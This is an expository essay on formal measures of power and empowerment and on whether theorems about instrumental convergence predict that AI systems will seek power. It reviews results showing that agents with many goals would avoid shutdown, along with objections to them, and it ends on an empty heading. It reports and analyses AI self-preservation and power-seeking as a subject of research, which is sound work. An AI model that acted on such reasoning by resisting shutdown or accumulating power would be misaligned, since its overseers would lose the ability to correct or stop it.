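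Turner and Tadepalli show how much the decision procedure matters with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that begins with the player in a room full of traps and offers five actions. Suppose that four of them are fatal and only climbing down the ladder is safe. A procedure that picks the action with the highest immediate reward would choose a fatal action under at least four times as many reward functions as it would choose the ladder. A procedure that picks according to where the player ends up would choose the ladder under most reward functions, because every future in which the player survives begins there. The same counting argument gives opposite predictions for the two procedures. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargeting over immediate actions less worrying and less useful in practice.

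In the actual game, far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so a procedure that could aim for any of them would usually leave. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, could not learn to leave the first room under any of the reward functions that Turner and Tadepalli considered. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can probably be redirected by changing its reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, because a system is more useful if it can be aimed at many different tasks, and that sufficiently advanced training would therefore tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. They note that the theorem doesn't apply to a system whose choices can't be retargeted, and that it is no cause for concern if the system's interests match people's.

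### Goals that fit the training

People don't give agents goals at random, and training is supposed to select for good ones. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, examine how much of the argument for power-seeking still holds after training. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour is compatible with both wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end. If someone moves the coin, an agent that learned the goal of reaching the end runs past it.

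Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or do something else. Shutting down leads to a terminal state, which in their model pays its reward only once. (In Turner and colleagues' model, a terminal state keeps paying.) The other actions can lead to recurrent states, to which the agent can return again and again. If *r*_off is the reward for shutdown, *r* is the reward of a recurrent state and *N* is the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted, then shutdown can be optimal only if

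$$r_{\text{off}}\ge N r$$

For a state where the agent can stay permanently, a discount factor of 0.9 gives *N* = 10. Whenever *N* is greater than 1, swapping the two rewards makes the agent avoid shutdown, because it can then collect the larger reward repeatedly. With *n* such recurrent states there are *n* different swaps, so by Turner and Tadepalli's theorem at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This lower bound is 80% for four recurrent states and 99% for 99 recurrent states.

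The proof relies on six assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list themselves:

- the agent learns a goal during training;
- that goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set, with every goal equally likely;
- there are finitely many states and actions;
- no reward is negative;
- the discount factor is high;
- the agent cannot reach any state it visited in training from the new situation.

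Without the ban on negative rewards, the agent could prefer to shut down. If every state gave a reward of −1, the agent's total discounted reward would be −1 for shutting down and −10 for staying in a recurrent state at a discount factor of 0.9.

The most important assumptions are the random draw and the complete break with the training states. Together they mean that training places no constraint on how the agent values anything in the new situation. Any rearrangement of the rewards there is still compatible with training, so the agent again has a random goal over the states that matter. Real training might instead lead an agent to treat new states like similar old ones, so an agent that had learned to accept shutdown in training might accept it elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramar ask for further work on how likely their assumptions are to hold. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*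 (2025) argues more generally that results with substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis.

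## Is empowerment the thing that many different goals make useful?

If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, a wide range of goals make the same few things useful. Those things might amount to empowerment. If they do, a number calculated without knowing an agent's goal would measure what is useful for nearly every goal.

### The case for saying yes

Klyubin and colleagues came close to this idea in 2005, three years before Omohundro's paper on AI drives. They hypothesised that a "local and universal utility function" could speed up evolution by smoothing the fitness landscape, so that small improvements bring small benefits instead of none. In their account, people and animals seek situations in which one "could do many different things if one wanted to". The phrase "if one wanted to" connects empowerment with goals because it leaves open what one will want.

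In the researchers' maze, cells with high empowerment tended to have short average distances to other cells. This is slight evidence that empowerment is useful for many goals, because if each possible goal is to reach a particular cell, an agent in a high-empowerment cell tends to have less far to travel on average. The researchers add that this link would no longer hold if a predator entered the maze.

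In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell (2022) calls empowerment "instrumentally convergent for nearly all final goals". He argues from the difficulty of planning far ahead. A person reproduces about 32 years after birth, or roughly 100 billion cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms. No brain can plan in detail over so many steps, so it needs a nearer target that serves almost any distant one. Cannell claims that as the planning horizon grows, the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals merge into one "convergent golden path", and that empowerment estimates this path.

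As evidence that the plans merge quickly, he cites experiments in which agents driven by empowerment or related measures behaved sensibly. But those experiments mostly studied agents with no other goal, and they did not compare the best plans for many different goals. In the school-leaver example, the best plans differ. Over a long enough horizon, empowerment is 1.58 bits at trade school and 1 bit at college, yet going straight to college is best for two thirds of the goals. This is a problem for the golden path, but less of one for the weaker claim that empowerment is rarely a bad thing to seek, because a very patient agent loses almost nothing by going to trade school first.

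Omohundro and Bostrom begin with an intelligent agent that has a goal, and conclude that it will seek control as a means. Wissner-Gross reverses this order. He told Gizmodo that intelligence may emerge from "the effort of trying to take control of the world", and in particular of all possible futures. Edge's *Intelligence As a Property* similarly describes upright walking, tool use and cooperation as side effects of a process that maximises future freedom of action. In the Gizmodo interview, Wissner-Gross also predicts that AI systems will resist confinement. Omohundro would agree, but he would say a machine resists because confinement gets in the way of its goal, whereas Wissner-Gross sees resisting confinement as close to what intelligence is.

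His evidence is weak. It comes from the simulations of causal path entropy, which does not measure control, since it gives the hub and the roulette room the same score. He also argues that good players of chess and Go try to preserve their freedom of action, and that the best Go programs choose the move that keeps the largest fraction of possible wins. But counting wins requires a definition of winning, and a program that kept the most possible games open, won or lost, would not favor winning.

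### Wanting empowerment and needing it

An agent can seek empowerment for its own sake or because it expects to use it, and these motives lead to different behaviour once the agent is empowered. In the hub with the extra "wait" button, an agent that values only empowerment never leaves. An agent that wants to be in end room 3 presses button 3, because it values its options only as a means of getting there.

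A commenter on Cannell's essay objects to valuing empowerment on other people's behalf. An agent that wanted only to empower a person would want them to collect resources and never spend them, whereas people want fun and an end to suffering for their own sake, not as a means to control. Cannell accepts that long-term planning favours saving over spending. He suggests discounting the future at the rate people do, but warns that too much discounting makes the plans for different goals diverge again. His claim that these plans converge is therefore about goals far in the future, and eating lunch may not be the most empowering action for someone who is hungry now.

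The two motives are hard to tell apart in one case, when an agent does not yet know its goal. Such an agent should keep its options open, as with the corkscrew, even if it doesn't value options for their own sake. It will behave like an empowerment maximiser until it learns its goal.

### The same ranking can still lead to different choices

On the four rooms, empowerment and POWER give the same ranking.

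| Starting room | Empowerment, in bits | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 2 | 0.8 |
| Slippery hub | 0.643 | 0.68 |
| Closed cell | 0 | 0.5 |
| Roulette room | 0 | 0.5 |

When an agent can choose with certainty among *k* permanent outcomes, its empowerment is log₂ *k*. If each outcome has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about where it ends up, its POWER is *k*/(*k* + 1). The two measures agree because both increase with *k*, so both rank such places by how many outcomes they offer.

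Empowerment and POWER rise at very different rates, though. Each doubling of the number of outcomes adds 1 bit of empowerment, while POWER cannot exceed 1. The slippery hub has less than a third of the hub's empowerment, but its advantage in POWER over the closed cell is 60% of the hub's.

These differences matter when chance is involved. Suppose one door leads to the slippery hub, and another leads to the hub or the closed cell with equal probability. Average empowerment is 1 bit behind the second door, compared with 0.643 bits in the slippery hub, so an agent following the usual rule for maximising empowerment chooses the second door. But average POWER is 0.65 behind that door and 0.68 in the slippery hub, so an agent that had to choose before learning its reward function would do better on average in the slippery hub. Even in this small world, then, maximising empowerment is not the best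 way to prepare for an unknown goal.

### Three worlds that separate empowerment from POWER

Turner and colleagues use three small worlds to argue that empowerment can give the wrong answer. They first object that empowerment requires choosing an arbitrary horizon, which ignores how much the agent cares about later rewards. Lengthening the horizon does not always avoid this choice. In one of their worlds, empowerment never settles as the horizon grows, because it depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

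A simple world of this kind has a central room with one button for a left room and another for a right room. In either side room, every button leads back to the centre. An agent that starts in the centre can be in either side room after one step, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. After two steps it must be back in the centre, so it has 0 bits. Its empowerment keeps alternating between 1 and 0 bits as the number of steps grows, but its POWER settles as the discount factor approaches 1. The agent spends half its time in the better side room, with an average reward of 2/3, and half in the centre, with an average reward of 1/2, so its POWER approaches 7/12, or about 0.58.

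The other two worlds have the same empowerment at every horizon, although the agent has more control in one than in the other. In a small version of these worlds, the agent first chooses between two black rooms, then moves to one of two red rooms and stays there. In the linked world, each black room leads to only one red room. In the free world, the agent can go from either black room to either red room.

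In both worlds, the agent can be in either of two black rooms after one step and in either of two red rooms after any longer time, so its empowerment is always 1 bit. Suppose the left black room and the right red room each give a reward of 1, and all the others give 0. In the free world, the agent can collect both rewards by going left and then right. In the linked world, going left leads to the left red room, so the agent has to give up one reward to get the other.

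Empowerment doesn't capture the difference because it depends only on where the agent is after *n* steps, not on how it got there. POWER does capture it. With a discount factor of 0.5 and uniform rewards, POWER is about 0.62 in the linked world and 0.67 in the free one. The gap closes as the discount factor approaches 1, because a perfectly patient agent gives almost no weight to a room it passes through once.

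As a possible repair, Turner and colleagues suggest using the channel capacity between the agent's actions and its whole trajectory under stationary policies. (A stationary policy does not change with time, and a deterministic one always takes the same action in the same state.) This works in both examples. The linked world allows two trajectories and the free world four, so they score 1 and 2 bits. In the world with the central room, deterministic stationary policies allow two trajectories, one always visiting the left room and the other always visiting the right, so the score is 1 bit at every horizon. Without the restriction to stationary policies, the score would grow without limit because the agent could choose again on each visit to the centre. Turner and colleagues still consider POWER better suited to decision processes because it is defined directly by how well an agent can do.

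### Individual power

Counting trajectories does not settle whether the control is good for anything. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, complain that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. Their alternative, individual power, starts with a list of goals that a person might have. Each goal is a set of states in which it counts as attained. The person's capability for goal *g* from state *s* is

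$$C(s,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g \text{ is attained in } s\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is terminal and } g \text{ is not attained}\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C(s',g)\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is the probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, reduced by the discount factor γ for each step of delay. It depends on a model of how the person would actually behave, which may include mistakes. Individual power combines the capabilities into one number:

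$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ sets how much reliability counts. With ζ = 1, two goals that are certain to be reached give 1 bit, and so do four goals with a 50% chance each. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham consider a natural choice, the two certain goals still give 1 bit, but the four uncertain ones give 0. They derive this form from several requirements, including that an unreachable goal adds nothing, that reaching a goal reliably is better than having only a chance of reaching it, and that power in two independent situations adds up.

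Suppose the goals are to reach each of the four end rooms, and delay does not matter. Individual power in the hub is 2 bits. In the slippery hub it is log₂(4 × 0.7), or 1.49 bits, with ζ = 1 and 0.97 bits with ζ = 2. In the roulette room it is 0 with ζ = 1, because a person still gets what they want a quarter of the time by luck. In the closed cell no goal is attainable, and the formula gives minus infinity. (Heitzig and Potham rule out negative values by requiring every state to satisfy at least one goal, so that someone in the cell has attained the goal of being there.)

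Relying on what a person would actually do also avoids the winning lottery ticket problem. In Cannell's version for empowerment, a naive calculation counts billions of dollars in cryptocurrency as available to almost anyone, because some sequence of keystrokes would unlock it.

### A chain from attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power with empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. Imagine an observer who knows how a person would act for each of *N* goals but does not know which one the person has. Goal revelation is the number of bits that the trajectory gives the observer, on average, about the goal:

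$$\text{Rev}(s)=I(G;\xi\mid s)$$

*G* is the goal and ξ is the trajectory. Revelation reaches its maximum of log₂ *N* bits when the trajectory always identifies the goal, and is zero when the person does the same thing whatever their goal.

Their theorem, published in November 2026, puts the quantities in order:

$$B(s)\ \le\ I(G;\xi\mid s)\ \le\ I(A\to\xi\mid s)\ \le\ E(s)$$

*B*(*s*) is a lower bound calculated from individual power, *I*(*A* → ξ | *s*) is the directed information from the person's actions to the trajectory, and *E*(*s*) is empowerment. Empowerment here allows feedback and counts whole trajectories, so it already includes the fix that Turner and colleagues suggested, except for the restriction to stationary policies. The theorem assumes that all goals are equally likely, that no trajectory satisfies two of them, and that nobody has attained one before the person acts. It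 also requires any AI system in the environment to act on the current state alone.

**Why the floor cannot exceed revelation.** The observer can guess the goal by checking which one the trajectory satisfied. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right, and someone who can usually guess the goal must have learned something about it. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns the error rate into a limit on the remaining uncertainty. Individual power guarantees that the error rate is at most

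$$e=1-\frac{2^{I(s)}}{N}$$

and the floor is then

$$B(s)=\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1)$$

where *h*(*e*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *e*. If *e* is no better than the error rate of random guessing, the floor is zero.

Revelation cannot exceed directed information because a person's goal can affect the world only through what the person does. The trajectory cannot carry more information about the goal than the actions put into it. The proof needs directed information because people react to what they see. For example, suppose the states are pure noise, and the person's only action is to report whether the first state matched their goal. The states alone reveal nothing about the goal, but the states and the report together do. Ordinary arguments about information passing along a chain therefore do not apply.

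Directed information cannot exceed empowerment. If the observer averages over the goals, the person's behaviour is one way of choosing actions, and empowerment is the maximum directed information over all such ways.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the derivations. The proofs are short and use standard inequalities, so a reader can check them by hand.

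In the slippery hub with ζ = 1, all four quantities in the chain are equal. The guaranteed error rate is 0.3, which leaves the observer with at most 1.357 bits of uncertainty about the goal. The floor is therefore 2 − 1.357 = 0.643 bits, which equals the room's empowerment, so revelation and directed information must also be 0.643 bits. All four quantities are 2 bits in the hub and 0 in the roulette room.

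Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is always at least as large as empowerment if a fully rational person makes one choice, each outcome is a goal and ζ = 1. It is therefore normal that individual power in the slippery hub, at 1.49 bits, is larger than empowerment. The floor in the chain is a function of individual power, not individual power itself.

### Nine bits of empowerment and no attainable goal

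In the four rooms, every outcome that an agent can control is also somebody's goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built a case where this isn't true. A person has three steps and starts in a central room that has doors to four goal rooms and a board of seven switches. An AI system decides whether the doors or the switches work.

If the switches work and the doors are blocked, the person can flip any one of the seven switches at each step or leave them all alone. That gives eight distinguishable choices per step and 8³ = 512 trajectories over three steps, so empowerment is 9 bits. But someone who wants to be in a goal room can only push at a blocked door, which has no effect, so they attain no goal and you can't tell from the trajectory what they wanted.

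If the doors work and the switches are frozen, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of three times, or not enter one at all. These 13 trajectories give an empowerment of log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. The person can attain any goal with certainty, and revelation reaches its maximum of 2 bits. An AI system that maximised the person's empowerment would still block the doors, because that would add 5.30 bits. Adding switches or steps can make the difference arbitrarily large. With four goals, five switches are enough to give the board the higher score.

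A person could use the switches to signal which room they want, but that would convey at most 2 bits of information and would not open a door.

Whether POWER and empowerment disagree in this example depends on which goals POWER averages over. If every combination of room and switch positions has its own random reward, a perfectly patient agent with the switches can choose among 128 permanent situations, which gives it a POWER of 0.99. With the doors it can choose among only five, counting the central room, which gives it a POWER of 0.83. POWER then favours the board, as empowerment does. If rewards depend only on which room the agent is in, the switches are useless and POWER favours the doors, with 0.83 against 0.5 for the board.

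### Swapped buttons

Revelation has its own weakness, which is that it can be high even when nobody gets what they want. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee, and it delivers the chosen drink 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. If people are equally likely to want either drink, the result reveals 0.9 bits about what they wanted, because a delivered drink always identifies the goal. The floor from individual power is 0.531 bits. Now suppose someone swaps the wires, so that each button delivers the other drink. An observer who knows about the swap learns just as much as before, but nobody gets the drink they want, and the floor falls to zero.

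| Interface | Empowerment, in bits | Goal revelation, in bits | How often people attain their goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working switches, blocked doors | 9 | 0 | Never |
| Working doors, frozen switches | 3.70 | 2 | Always |
| Drinks machine wired correctly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Drinks machine with swapped wires | 0.9 | 0.9 | Never |

If the machine has only these two buttons, its channel capacity is 0.9 bits with either wiring, so the swap does not change empowerment. It does not change POWER either, since an optimal agent would press the other button. It does change individual power, which depends on a person's actual behaviour, because this person keeps pressing the button with the right label. If they learned about the swap and adjusted, the measures would agree again. The difference therefore matters most when people do not understand the system they are using or have too little time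 to learn.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a bound on revelation that someone could estimate from records of a system in use, even when goals overlap. It compares *p*, how often people's pursuit satisfies their goal, with *q*, how often the same trajectories would satisfy a goal picked at random:

$$\text{Rev}(s)\ \ge\ p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

For the correctly wired machine, *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.45, so the bound is 0.65 bits. For the swapped machine, *p* is 0 and *q* is still 0.45, and the bound is higher, at 0.86 bits, because always getting the wrong drink is very unlikely to happen by chance. Anyone who monitors a system with this bound therefore also has to check that people succeed more often than chance would predict.

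### How often the measures agree

The switchboard and the swapped wires are deliberately extreme cases. To test less contrived ones, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person could take one of eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. The outcomes were the goals, and the person always took the action most likely to lead to the one they wanted.

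The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, average revelation was 0.497 bits and the average floor was 0.274 bits. Most of what stayed hidden about people's goals was hidden by noise in the outcomes, not by people with different goals acting alike.

Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, while revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Two unrelated measures would pick the same state out of 50 only 2% of the time, so the researchers' comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. When empowerment and revelation disagreed, the difference was usually small. On average, the state with the highest revelation had more empowerment than about 98% of the states in its environment. Across all pairs of states, empowerment and revelation gave the same order about 88% of the time, and empowerment and the floor did so about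 79% of the time.

These figures probably overstate how well empowerment would do elsewhere. Every outcome was a goal, so there were no useless switches, and no wires were swapped. The agreement also fell as the researchers added actions and outcomes. Each person made only one choice, so the simulation does not test the long horizons that Cannell's argument relies on.

### Empowerment under a performance requirement

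Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, try to give an agent a goal without making it give up all its options. Goal-directed empowerment is channel capacity restricted to ways of acting that are good enough for the goal:

$$\bar E_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;S_n\mid s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,A_1,\dots,A_n)\right]\ge \bar Q$$

*Q* is the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out a sequence of actions and then behaves optimally. The threshold *Q̄* is the lowest average someone will accept.

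Suppose end room 3 gives a single reward of 1 and the other end rooms give nothing. With a threshold of 0.25, an agent in the hub can still press all the buttons equally often, so it keeps the full 2 bits. With a threshold of 0.7, the most varied choice is to press button 3 with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1, which gives 1.36 bits. With a threshold of 1, the agent must always press button 3, so goal-directed empowerment is 0.

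Catenacci Volpi and Polani found the same trade-off in a nine-by-nine grid where an agent loses one point for each step before the goal. An agent that chose its next two moves to achieve full empowerment, an average of 1.93 bits, would lose about 1.8 points on average. As the researchers gave the goal more weight, both the empowerment and the loss fell towards zero.

With this compromise, the agent can also fail to reach its goal. In one world, the shortest route ran through a narrow tunnel, where an agent has few options. With a low weight on the goal, the agent stopped at the entrance. With a slightly higher weight, it took one step inside and stopped, and only a much higher weight made it go all the way through. Catenacci Volpi and Polani compare this to caution, or to an agent that suspects its goal may change. Stopping makes sense if a new goal might appear elsewhere, but if the goal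 is fixed, the agent is failing at its task.

Goal-directed empowerment only partly solves the switchboard problem. A strict enough threshold would exclude the useless switches, but someone has to supply the goal, and the remaining capacity still counts every difference the agent can control, whether or not it would help with a future goal.

### When empowerment is a good stand-in

The case for using empowerment is strongest when an agent is about to make a lasting choice, does not yet know what it will want, is about equally likely to want any of the outcomes it can control, and knows how to bring them about. A state from which the agent can reliably reach more outcomes is then useful for more goals, and counting those outcomes is enough. Noise complicates this, because empowerment in bits does not correspond to how much reward an agent can expect. When the goal depends on what happens along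 the way, the calculation has to include the whole trajectory.

In practice, the hardest condition to meet is that people care about the differences being counted. A designer can correct the result for the switchboard by calculating empowerment with a sensor that reports only which room the person is in. This change lowers empowerment from 9 bits to 0 when the doors are blocked and leaves it at 3.70 bits when they work. But the designer could choose that sensor only because they already knew that people wanted to be in the rooms and did not care about the switches. A designer can calculate empowerment without knowing an agent's particular goal, but it tracks usefulness only if someone has first decided what kinds of goals matter. Correcting the result for the swapped wires instead requires knowing how people will actually behave.

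## Do these results show that real AI systems will seek power?

The theorems cannot show this on their own. They identify the best choices for most goals in a mathematical model, but what a real AI system does also depends on which goals it has and what it would give up for power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that arguments about AI risk tend to run together:

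- power would help with a wide range of goals;
- a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power;
- they are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis contains only the first two. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe also needs the last one, which is much harder to establish. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some money, but very few want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people in them.

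The theorems support, in an exact but narrow sense, the claim that power helps with many goals. They also support part of the claim about pursuit, because they describe what optimal agents would choose if every rearrangement of their rewards were equally likely. They don't support the catastrophic claim. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goal, but, as Thorstad points out, that goal might be to save the whales. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others is only a conjecture.

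### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad's first objection is that a result about shutdown doesn't address whether agents will have catastrophic goals. He reads it as saying that an agent that already has such goals would resist being switched off. He seems to dismiss the result too quickly, because the theorem doesn't assume that the agent's goal is harmful. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would be a problem if it resisted correction, even if it never tried to control anyone. But Thorstad is right that resisting shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity.

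He also argues that designers could easily remove the threat that the theorems describe. They could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. For example, suppose the foyer has one door to the hub and another to a dormitory of ten connected rooms, and the agent can stay in any of the ten. If every room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a perfectly patient agent chooses the dormitory 71% of the time, because ten of the fourteen places where it could settle are there.

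If real agents would behave like this, designers could make them harmless by offering them a dormitory. But if they would notice that the ten rooms are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what they do, and it gives no reason to expect them to avoid a single shutdown state.

A defender of the theorems could reply that only differences the agent cares about should count. For an agent with goals in the outside world, all ten rooms count as one outcome, while staying active allows many, so the argument for avoiding shutdown applies again. I think this is the better response to the dilemma, but it requires an assumption about what the agent cares about, and the theorems were supposed to need very few such assumptions.

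Thorstad's deepest objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so rearrangements of those values matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down, even though most rearrangements of its values would make it stay on. Similarly, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he did not avoid those values by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

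Turner and colleagues accept part of this, acknowledging that designers are more likely to write some reward functions than others. Krakovna and Kramar do too, considering only goals that fit the agent's training, although they then assume that training leaves the agent's values in new situations completely open. But Thorstad's comparison holds only if training shapes an AI's values about as reliably as his upbringing shaped his.

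### Could training produce the wrong goals?

Joe Carlsmith has argued that training could go badly wrong, as have Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. According to Thorstad, they argue that designers may reward the wrong thing, that an agent may learn a goal that stops matching the intended one in new situations, and that either mistake may be hard to detect. He gives a simple example of each mistake. An agent that lost reward for every dry tomato it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

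Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple, and that language models understand what people mean much better. He asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model knew the right answer, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do if it had real tools and a task it could not finish without doing something wrong. A more capable system with bad goals would also have good reason to give the same answer.

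Carlsmith's argument also relies on a weaker claim than Thorstad's catastrophic claim, which is about a wide range of agents. In Thorstad's summary, Carlsmith says only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways. If a single very capable system could do enough damage, the risk would be serious even if most systems behaved well. But the argument would then depend less on instrumental convergence and mainly on how often training fails, how badly it fails, and whether anyone could stop the resulting system.

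### What would an agent with random desires choose?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption Thorstad disputes. He supposes that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random, and asks what she would probably do.

Sia's desires assign a number to every way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her more. Gallow puts a probability distribution over all such assignments, specifies a decision, and works out which option has the highest expected value. An option counts as a convergent means if she is more likely to choose it than if she picked at random. This is a generous test, since with four options a probability of 26% would be enough.

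He first proves that if two options in a one-off decision have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each of them, so we can guarantee almost nothing about an agent's choice without knowing its desires. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and acquire resources on the way. Someone who would be glad to be a billionaire may also have no reason to try to become one, because the attempt takes time and will probably fail.

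Gallow does find three biases. Sia tends to choose options that leave less to chance, options that preserve her present desires, and options that give her more choices later. To see why the first bias arises, suppose one door leads to end room 1, another to end room 2, and a third to end room 3 or 4 on the toss of a coin. If the rooms have independent uniform rewards, all three doors have the same value on average. But the third door's value is the average of two rewards, so it is less likely to be very high or very low, and only a very high value is likely to be the best of three. The agent therefore chooses the third door 29% of the time and each of the others 35% of the time.

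He finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list: survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology and resources. He concludes that the biases he does find at best weakly support the idea that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

The most natural reply is that instrumental convergence is about getting into a good position for later choices, so we shouldn't expect to find it in one-off decisions. The bias Gallow describes towards having more choices later is much closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a similar idea to argue that survival is a convergent goal after all. An agent that survives can still do nothing, just as if it no longer existed, but it also has other options, so it should be at least as well placed whatever its goal.

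This argument works only if doing nothing has the same result as being destroyed, but the two are very different for an agent whose goal is to not exist. Gallow also argues, as Thorstad reports, that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer other agents to interact with.

Other philosophers have questioned parts of the argument that Gallow does not reject. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's thesis first needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, such as making the goal more likely to be achieved.

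### When power cannot rank the options

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis than Thorstad or Gallow, but he proves a limit on what the thesis can predict. His agents move through a decision tree, where either the agent's choice or chance determines the next step, and each path ends in a final outcome. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

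He then considers an agent with random goals that always maximises its expected utility. The distribution of goals must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no assignment of utilities, and give zero probability to complete indifference. He makes no other assumptions about it. The strength of his results depends on what "a wider range" means:

| How the more powerful position differs from the other | What a random agent does when choosing between them |
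|---|---|
| It offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones | Is more likely to choose it |
| It extends the range of lotteries in every direction | Is almost certain to choose it |
| It offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones, once some outcomes swap names | Is at least as likely to choose it |
| It extends the range in every direction, once some outcomes swap names | Is more likely to choose it |

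If the range extends in every direction, the agent can improve on its best lottery no matter what it wants. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might extend the range this way, at least approximately. An agent would then accept some risk to gain more of them. But he admits that real choices will rarely fit the stricter definitions, since most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

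His negative result concerns choices where neither position gives the agent clearly more power. Suppose the foyer leads to two new rooms. In the veto room, the agent names one end room to avoid and lands in each of the other three with probability 1/3. In the boost room, it names one end room to favour, reaches it with probability 1/2, and lands in each of the other three with probability 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please might value three end rooms at 1 and the fourth at 0, while an agent that is hard to please might value only one room at 1 and the other three at 0.

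| | Veto room | Boost room |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility if easy to please | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expected utility if hard to please | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 0.415 | 0.208 |
| POWER, with uniform rewards | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the other wants a better chance of the one good outcome. So the room a random agent is more likely to prefer depends on which kind of goal is more common. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no single complete ranking of positions correctly shows, for every distribution of goals he allows, which of any two a random agent is at least as likely to choose.

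Empowerment is a complete ranking, since it gives every state a number, so the proof applies to it. Empowerment ranks the veto room higher, by two to one, although a hard-to-please agent would choose the boost room. POWER calculated with uniform rewards is the same for both rooms. It would differ under another distribution of rewards, but someone would have to know which distribution was right.

Absolute power is an exception. In Tarsney's sense, an agent has absolute power if it can bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent in the hub has it if the four end rooms are the only outcomes. No utility maximiser could do better, whatever its goal. Being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive, because small changes in the probabilities an agent can achieve make only small changes in its expected utility.

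How much an agent would risk for absolute power still depends on its goal. Suppose an agent in the veto room can gamble on getting into the hub, but will end up in a worthless room if it loses. The hard-to-please agent should accept any gamble with more than a 1/3 chance of success. The easy-to-please agent should refuse every gamble, because the veto room already gives it everything it wants. Convergence is therefore most worrying for a very capable agent that is dissatisfied with what it can get without absolute power. Tarsney thinks convergence may predict very little in a world with many competing powers, where nobody can hope to control everything and trying is dangerous.

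He also distinguishes gaining power from taking it away from others. If friends are ordering pizza and each would give way to any of the others, every one of them has absolute power over the toppings. People compete for power only when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

Tarsney's best reply to the sceptics is that even an uncertain tendency to seek power is a reason for caution if most possible goals make power useful and nobody can be sure before release that training has produced one of the exceptions. He says a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. However, he doesn't claim that real systems will have anything like random goals, and he leaves open whether making them safe will be hard. Answering either question requires evidence about real systems.

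### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

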